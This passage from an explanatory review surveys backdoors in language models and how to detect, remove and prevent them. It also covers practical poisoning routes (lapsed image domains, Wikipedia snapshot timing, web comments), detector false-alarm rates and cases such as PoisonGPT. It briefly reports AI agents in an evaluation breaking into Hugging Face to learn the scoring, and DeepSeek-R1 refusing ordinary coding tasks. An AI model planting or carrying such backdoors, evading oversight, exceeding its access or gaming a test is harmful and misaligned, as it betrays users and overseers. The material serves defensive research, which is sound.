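Step 3 cannot find a trigger that is not a string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on 18 models in which a certain kind of task activates the bias. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the biased content. A lower threshold would not have helped, since the median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for the clean ones. The scanner did flag two other models that had ordinary trigger strings.

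Sometimes a model leaks almost nothing about its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to it, though this check used one sampling setting rather than the scanner's 510. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, studied an easier problem. They assumed that the defender knows the payload, and they looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

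Developers have tested most of these detectors only on backdoors they planted themselves. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of payload, which should allow fairer comparisons. They score each defence on whether it recovers the planted trigger without access to the training data.

### Do triggers use a separate pathway?

Bullwinkel and colleagues infer from the attention pattern that a model may process a trigger through a "somewhat segregated computation pathway". Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make a Gaperon model continue an English text in French or German.

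Each layer of a transformer has many attention units working side by side, called heads. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, the researchers gave the model a fake trigger, also in Latin, and replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They then measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They found the heads that normally carry the output language in a similar way, using foreign-language texts instead of triggers, and compared the top ten heads on each list:

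overlap = heads on both lists ÷ heads on either list

The overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same (3/17 and 6/14). The expected overlap between two random lists is below 0.01.

These results don't really conflict, because they concern different backdoors and different measurements. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much the prompt attends to the trigger, while Lasnier and colleagues measured which heads carry the trigger's effect to the output. A model could recognise a trigger more or less in isolation and then act on it through its ordinary language heads. In Gaperon, recognition happens early, 7.5% to 25% of the way through the layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied language-switching backdoors and found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, relaying the signal and tracking the language. Features that detected the trigger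 almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour.

The payloads probably matter too. A model that always writes the same hostile sentence can ignore the rest of the prompt, but a model that switches to German has to write a continuation that fits the English text before it. The attention pattern was already weaker in the models that wrote flawed code.

For defence, the main disagreement is over how abnormal a model looks when its backdoor is triggered. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors which search for unusual internal activity could miss backdoors that use the model's normal machinery. None of the 47 models the scanner was tested on came from the Gaperon family, so its results don't address this warning. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing attention heads in the same way.

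### Probes that watch a running model

An earlier method from Anthropic monitors the model's internal activity as it runs. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted simple linear classifiers, called probes, to the activations of Hubinger's sleeper agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes still identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

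A probe, however, classifies inputs rather than checkpoints. It can flag the trigger when it arrives, but a customer deciding whether to install the model has no triggered input to give it. Bullwinkel and colleagues make much the same objection.

### When most alarms are false

Zeng and colleagues, whose Lazarus attack plants a command by rewriting a few idle neurons, also used AI agents to look for ways to detect it. The resulting detector examines only the weights, without an original model for comparison. It combines five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, such as whether any has unusually large weights or points strongly towards one token. The researchers fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on another 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

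Those figures sound good until one considers how rare backdoors may be. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 on a download site has a Lazarus backdoor. Among 100,000 checkpoints, the detector would catch about 91 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged checkpoint has a backdoor is therefore

(0.001 × 0.914) ÷ (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.009

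or just under 1%. More than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect all 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints directly, one at a time, for up to two hours each. The last column below uses the same assumption that one in 1,000 checkpoints has a backdoor.

| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of alarms that would be correct |
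|---|---|---|---|
| Five-measurement detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |

Astra's alarms are the most trustworthy, even though it misses more edits than the detector. But its false-positive rate is based on only one of the 103 clean checkpoints, because it gave no verdict on the other 102. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints, but also 47 of the edited ones. The detector's false-positive rate is also uncertain, since 3 out of 31 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 25%. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, so these figures may not hold for other models or other kinds of edit.

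An alarm from the detector still helps in deciding where to look next, because it raises the chance of a backdoor about ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%. For a checkpoint that passes, the chance is only about 0.01%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing the detector on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and the scanner's test included 13 clean models.

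The problem is worse for a probe that checks every prompt, because a trigger is usually much rarer among prompts than one in 1,000.

### Comparison with the original weights

Many false alarms come from judging a checkpoint on its own. Some of the thousands of neurons in a clean model are naturally odd, and a detector can't distinguish them from edited neurons without the original model for comparison. Subtracting the original's weights removes everything the two models have in common. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is grounds for an alarm, and naturally odd neurons can't cause a false one.

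Most published variants differ from the original model because their makers have fine-tuned or compressed them. Zeng and colleagues still recommend the comparison, because fine-tuning and compression change many weights, while a Lazarus edit changes a few by a lot.

A backdoor that came from fine-tuning is harder to separate, since the same training produced both the backdoor and the innocent changes. Khilar designed a method for this case that can recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token k, it calculates

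s(k) = size of [(suspect weights − reference weights) × x(k)]

where x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer. A large s(k) means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

Subtraction alone was not enough. When Khilar ranked all the tokens by s(k) for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models and used them to work out what is normal for each token:

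z(k) = (s(k) − average for clean models) ÷ standard deviation for clean models

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest z among the roughly 50,000 in the vocabulary was part of the trigger. Without the second step, the method recovered nothing. A detector based on the same statistic initially flagged two of six clean models, but flagged none after an adjustment for the overall size of the weight changes.

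This is much more useful than a warning alone, because an auditor can build phrases around the token and test them. But the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and their task, answering capital-city questions, was synthetic. Khilar also cites another kind of weight analysis, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion; guessing would score 0.5. Comparing a model with the original can't reveal a backdoor that the original already had, such as one planted in pretraining. Any of these detectors may also fail against an attacker who plans for it.

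### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Changing the weights that contain traces of a trigger may not remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

The simplest removal method is further training on clean examples. Two recent studies compared it with more elaborate methods in which the defender plants a backdoor of their own. The first four rows come from Kim and Lee and the last three from Iwahana and colleagues.

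| Payload and model | Trigger | ASR before | After clean or safety retraining | After the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, Llama 2 7B | Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Insults, Llama 2 7B | Grammatical pattern | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Insults, Llama 2 7B | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Insults, Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Nonsense string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
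| Harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Grammatical pattern | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

In the first study, retraining on 128 clean examples removed the backdoor triggered by GPT-4o's style but barely affected the other three. In the second, the retraining examples were refusals of harmful requests, and the results again varied greatly with the trigger. Li and colleagues had also found that ordinary fine-tuning hardly weakened backdoors that make a model give harmful answers.

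Kim and Lee's method, defensive poisoning, is for a developer who suspects that some of the training data is poisoned but doesn't know which examples. The developer adds four triggers of their own, each in 1% of the examples and paired with a string of random words as its payload. During training, the model learns to represent the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers in partly the same way, so that each sometimes produces the other's payload. The developer then trains the model to give normal answers when the known triggers appear, which also disrupts the attacker's trigger.

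The defence's success depended heavily on the number of added triggers. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, four triggers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.5% or less for every attack. With six, it was between 38.5% and 97.2%, and with one, the grammatical backdoor still worked 99.1% of the time. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger has no direct way to check which number works. The defence also lowered clean accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 90.4% when trained without poison, 78.0% to 84.9% when poisoned with the insult backdoors, and 76.6% to 81.2% after the defence.

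The dummy-backdoor method of Iwahana and colleagues also works on a finished checkpoint. The defender trains in a backdoor with a known trigger and the same kind of payload as the suspected one, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests when the known trigger appears. This works because triggers with the same purpose have similar effects inside the model. The researchers compared the directions in which different triggers shifted the model's activations, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. In the early layers, it varied. Like the Gaperon results, this suggests that a model may recognise triggers in different ways but respond to them through shared internal mechanisms.

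The defender has to guess the attacker's aim, because a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. After the treatment, general usefulness, scored from 0 to 10, rose slightly in Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 in Mistral. An older method, BEEAR, reduced the attack success rate of the nonsense string to 8.1%, but it made Llama much less useful, lowering its score from 5.3 to 1.6.

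A defender may also find it hard to tell whether removal has worked, because they can test only the trigger they know about, and that test can make removal look more successful than it was. In the Llama model with the Shakespearean trigger, the dummy trigger's success rate fell to zero while the attacker's trigger still worked on 7 of 99 requests. Hubinger's group had a more extreme version of this problem with adversarial training.

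When backdoors are rare, removal has one advantage over detection because a company can apply it to every model it downloads, without waiting for a detector to flag one. But each removal uses computing power and makes the model perform worse, and almost all of the models treated this way had no backdoor.

### Provenance, permissions and approval

Some protections work even if nobody can find the backdoor. A developer can guard against altered copies by publishing a signed manifest with a model. The manifest records where the model came from and how it has changed, and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the recipient can detect any alteration made after signing. Zeng and colleagues advise checking again after delivery, because somebody could alter the stored weights later.

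A signature would expose a Lazarus edit in a copy that somebody passes off as the official release. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data or an employee who alters the weights before signing, because an honest developer would sign the compromised model without knowing. Zeng and colleagues write that provenance establishes who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

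Limiting what the harness lets an agent do is the most dependable protection. Zeng and colleagues recommend denying an agent access to credentials, sensitive files and live systems unless it needs them, and recording its commands, file changes and network connections. The records may show the company what happened and which other agents use the same checkpoint, but they won't stop the first malicious command.

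They also recommend that a person approve an agent's commands, its changes to files and any data it sends out. Nobody can check every step of a long task, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that could do serious damage. Even then, a reviewer may mistake a malicious download for a normal installation step.

Permissions and approval do little against a payload that is only text. A slanted answer about a politician needs no special access, and a flaw in generated code can pass review like any other programming mistake. Companies can check generated code with the security tools they use on human-written code, because those tools look for flaws regardless of why the model wrote them.

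## Whether attackers can do this outside the laboratory

Scanning a model, retraining it and having a person approve its commands all cost time or money. How much of this a company should do depends on how likely an attack is. The argument that backdoors are an urgent problem has five premises:

1. A backdoor nearly always works once its trigger appears.
2. It survives any later training by a developer or customer.
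3. Ordinary testing does not reveal it.
4. Attackers can reach the training data or the weights of models that people use.
5. Companies run these models widely and let them act on real systems.

The experiments support the first three premises unevenly. Many attacks succeed more than 90% of the time, but changing the model or harness can halve that rate. Safety training removes some backdoors but not others. Ordinary tests miss most backdoors, and if backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms would be false. Most experiments assume the last two premises without testing them.

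### Four factors in the expected harm

For a company that installs a model, the expected harm over a year is

expected harm = P(the model has a backdoor) × P(the trigger appears, if it has one) × ASR × damage

Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $1 million, and a backdoored model has a 10% chance of meeting its trigger during the year.

| Chance that the model has a backdoor | Expected loss at an ASR of 45% | Expected loss at an ASR of 90% |
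|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.5 cents | 9 cents |
| 1 in 1,000 | $45 | $90 |

Doubling the attack success rate (ASR) doubles the expected loss, and an attack that starts at 45% can improve by a factor of 2.2 at most, because no ASR exceeds 100%. The change in the first factor, the chance that a model in use has a backdoor, multiplies the expected loss by a thousand. That chance is so poorly known that both rows of the table are defensible.

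Averages like these also hide the risk from targeted attacks. An attacker targeting a particular bank will tamper with a model the bank uses and pick a trigger he can deliver, which raises both the chance of a backdoor and the chance that the trigger appears. If the chance of a backdoor is one in ten and the trigger is certain to appear, the expected loss at an ASR of 90% is $90,000, a million times the smallest figure for that ASR in the table.

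The formula covers one company, but many may install the same checkpoint. With 10,000 companies, a one-in-1,000 chance of a backdoor and an ASR of 90%, the expected total loss is $900,000. The actual loss would almost certainly be zero, with a small chance that about 900 companies lose $1 million each.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* avoids multiplying such factors into an estimate because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments. That is a good reason not to publish a dollar figure for the real risk, but the multiplication still shows that the most important unknown is something other than the attack success rate.

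### Buying and editing parts of the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that a vast literature assumes an attacker can change the training data, and describes two ways to do so in practice.

Publishers of captioned image collections often distribute only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain hosting some of the images lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who later downloads the collection. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, for $60. They bought several lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation, altering 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) made a model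 misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Language models are more exposed to the second way, which uses Wikipedia. Wikipedia doesn't let automated programs crawl its live site and publishes periodic copies instead. Volunteers usually undo a malicious edit within minutes, but a copy made before they do so preserves the edit for good. Wikipedia also copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when each one's turn would come. Carlini and colleagues made no edits. They used past records to estimate

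share poisoned = average over all articles of (chance that nobody undoes the edit before the copy × 1 if the edit comes in time, or 0 if it comes too late)

An early edit gives volunteers longer to undo it, while a late one may miss the copy. With the best timing, the share was 6.5% of English articles. It was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages Carlini and colleagues examined, reaching 25.3% in one. They expect that limits on how fast users can edit and bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker below these figures.

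Zhang and colleagues used the English estimate to defend their assumption that an attacker could control 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, a family of open models, and 6.5% of that is just under 0.28% (they give 0.27%). This calculation assumes favorable conditions for the attacker, because the 6.5% is a share of articles. It equals the share of text only if the edited articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all their text.

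### What has changed since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six image collections began publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every image, so that users can reject altered ones. This check also rejects images with harmless changes. In one older collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three collections that appeared after the warning had no fingerprints.

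Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from being copied just after a malicious edit, or holding each copy back for a day so that moderators could correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Wikipedia is also a much smaller part of some newer datasets. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore control about 0.004% of the dataset's documents. But this smaller share offers little protection if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as it did when 250 were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so poisoning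 6.5% of them would produce about 400,000 poisoned documents.

The same paper examines a way in that doesn't depend on any one website, the comment sections under ordinary web pages. It estimates the chance that an attempt to comment on a random page puts the text into the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number is the share of 181,857 crawled pages that had a comment section. The second is the share of inserted comments that remained after software reduced the page to plain text. The third is the share of those pages that passed Dolma 3's filters. The same analysis ruled out automated advertisements, because the plain text that crawlers collect does not include them.

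At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. An attacker who skips pages without a comment section needs only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). A program could easily post that many if websites accepted them. The study couldn't establish whether they would, because it inserted its comments into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. Spam filters and moderators might stop most such comments.

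The comparison with 250 documents is also flawed because the comments are much shorter. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 3% as much poisoned text as the experiment used, and they might not plant a backdoor.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the study's tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind known to work with just 250 documents, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's preferences. The surviving claims had no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning removed most of their effect in the larger models.

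### Altered checkpoints

An attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint avoids all these filters. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. The company edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for models, under a name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI".

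In this case the trigger was a topic and the payload was a false fact. The demonstration showed that almost anybody can put a tampered model on a public hub, but not that a company would choose it over the original, and a careful buyer would notice the misspelt name. However, many checkpoints on public hubs legitimately come from people other than the original developer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists several kinds of people who could add a backdoor, including those who fine-tune a model, merge it with another or compress it. A customer who wants a compressed copy has no reason to suspect an unfamiliar publisher.

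Attackers can also upload model packages that contain ordinary malware. According to the paper, this is easier to do reliably than planting a backdoor in the weights. Malicious packages are evidence that hostile files can reach the hubs, but the ease of using them may also give criminals a reason not to try subtler attacks.

A break-in at the hub itself would be more serious, because an intruder who could write to the hub's storage could replace a trusted checkpoint under its real name. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. This was not a backdoor attack, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

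*Compositional Threat Analysis* connects the incident with another weakness. A model's files can include a template that arranges messages into a prompt, and a malicious template can change the model's behaviour without altering the weights. A signed manifest therefore has to cover every file.

Insiders have the easiest access. The original developer controls the training, the stored checkpoints, the tests and the records of where everything came from, so an employee with enough authority could tamper with both a model and the evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about sabotage by their own staff, so a lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. Outsiders find the later stages of training harder to reach than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check their post-training data by hand, which they cannot do with trillions of tokens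 of web text.

### The search for real cases

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used their first attack. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in the smaller collection, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, which edits a few idle neurons, when it announced the technique in 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of its full scenario, in which a dormant rule spreads through many agents and later makes them destroy data. This finding is narrow because a single backdoored checkpoint would not count as a case.

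Some public models do contain backdoors, but researchers planted the known examples, such as PoisonGPT and the harmless Latin triggers in the Gaperon models. None of these searches found a malicious backdoor. This is weak evidence that none exist, because a model with a good backdoor looks ordinary until somebody activates the backdoor, and even then the victim may blame a bug or a different kind of attack.

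A random survey of public checkpoints would replace a guess about the first factor with a measurement, which no improvement in ASR can do. The Lazarus detector described by Zeng and colleagues flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints. If one public checkpoint in 1,000 had such an edit, a random sample of 3,300 would contain about three that the detector could catch, and the chance of catching none would be about 5%. Investigators would also have to check roughly 320 false alarms, and a clean result would apply only to this kind of backdoor.

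Zhang and colleagues suggest a different measurement, in which developers could put harmless backdoors into large pretraining runs with varying amounts of poisoned data, then check which backdoors survive in the finished model. This would test the second premise on models of the size people use.

### The case of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes what may be the nearest thing to a backdoor in a widely used model. CrowdStrike, a security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, five times each, under 121 descriptions of who the code was for. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks.

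With no description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% rate, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. About 70% of the flawed answers in the Tibet condition would therefore be expected without any mention of Tibet.

Each description produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 and the answers are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points. Among 120 comparisons, one or two differences this large could arise by chance. The pattern is more convincing than this one figure, because CrowdStrike found significant effects for several mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. Another language model judged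 the code, and it was 91% accurate on the 85 answers that a person also scored.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, it wrote a detailed plan for the task before declining. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals must come from the weights.

The insecure code fits part of the definition of a backdoor, since a condition in the prompt changes the model's behaviour in a harmful way, but there is no proof that anybody chose that behaviour. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have linked certain names with negative qualities in general, with worse code as a side effect. Microsoft also warns that harmless failures in development can produce behaviour resembling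 a backdoor.

The flaws are equally dangerous to a customer in Tibet whatever their cause, but estimates of how often attackers plant backdoors should not include this case.

### How much the agent is allowed to do

The fifth premise is already partly true. Up to 90% of software developers used AI coding tools in 2025, according to a figure CrowdStrike cites. But that includes developers who use a large company's hosted model, and they are not exposed to a tampered checkpoint from a public hub.

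Permissions vary just as widely. *Compositional Threat Analysis* uses OpenClaw, a program for running agents, as an example. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program's command tool can create, edit or delete files wherever the host computer permits, and the sandbox that would confine the tool is off by default. The documentation also recommends stricter settings for untrusted material, but a company has to choose them.

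For an attack to cause lasting damage across many agents, the paper requires six things to be true:

- The malicious rule is present.
- It lasts until the attacker needs it.
- Something triggers it.
- The agent has the authority to act.
- A valuable target is within its reach.
- Containment and recovery fail.

The attack must also reach enough agents, whether through a shared model and a widely sent trigger, through poisoned shared memory, or by spreading from one agent to another. Scanning checkpoints doesn't detect poisoned memory, and filtering emails doesn't stop agents from infecting each other. Removing any one of the six conditions stops the attack however it spreads, so the paper favours permissions enforced outside the model and backups that the agents cannot touch.

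An attack needs all six conditions on the list, so laboratory success on individual steps doesn't show that a whole attack is likely to work. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time. If one of them held just 1% of the time, all six would hold less than 1% of the time. Experiments have demonstrated most of the steps separately, but according to the paper, evidence for every step is not evidence that anyone has carried out the whole attack.

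### Cheaper attacks and the defender's advantage

Sceptics can point out that most attackers have easier options. Someone who can put a trigger into a file that an agent will read can usually put an instruction there instead. This is prompt injection, and it doesn't require tampering with the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* accepts that a model without a backdoor can do substantial harm if it has too many permissions and is even modestly susceptible to such instructions. A dishonest company that hosts a model doesn't need a backdoor to steal its customers' data, because it already receives their prompts.

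This objection applies strongly to backdoors that need a secret phrase in somebody else's files. It is weaker when the trigger is a date or a popular subject, because the attacker doesn't have to put those there. It would also be weaker if developers taught their models to ignore injected instructions, because a backdoored model might still obey its trigger.

Sceptics can also cite Anthropic, which considers access to the training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned web page would be included could make that page longer. Anthropic also says poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

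The first point is persuasive for pretraining, and the comment study is only a partial answer to it. The second holds only if the defender has the data and inspects it. A developer may have the data and the staff to do this, but a customer who downloads a checkpoint has only the weights. Attackers can also test their text in advance against the filtering tools that open projects publish. If a developer finds poison in the pretraining data, removing its effects may mean retraining the model from scratch.

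Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected to the framing of Lazarus but also told ITPro that the research warrants preparation. His colleague Gabrielle Hempel said that hidden malicious behaviour is an old idea in security, and that the real concern is how much authority companies now give to models. They disagree less about what to do than about how much alarm to express. Hempel's point also explains how the risk can grow while attacks stay rare, since every new permission increases the damage an attack could do, which is the last factor in the formula.

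### What official bodies ask for

Governments and standards bodies mostly treat backdoors as one supply-chain risk among several. NIST's 2025 taxonomy recommends that publishers of web-scale datasets provide cryptographic fingerprints and that users check them, much as Carlini and colleagues proposed. As with signed models, checking a fingerprint does not catch poison that was already in the data when the fingerprint was made.

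The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks federal evaluators to check AI systems from adversary countries for security vulnerabilities, including possible backdoors. Such tests are worthwhile, but a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it has a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explicitly excludes origin as evidence, because anyone who later modifies or distributes a model could add a backdoor.

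The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, warns that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. If a popular model turned out to have a backdoor, its developer could publish a clean version but could not withdraw the copies already in use.

Microsoft is extending its rules for secure software development to cover data poisoning and prompt injection, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

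The strongest legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data or on the pretrained components they use. High-risk systems are those in listed fields such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. A coding agent with access to a company's servers may fall outside these fields, although a backdoor in that kind of system could do the most immediate damage.
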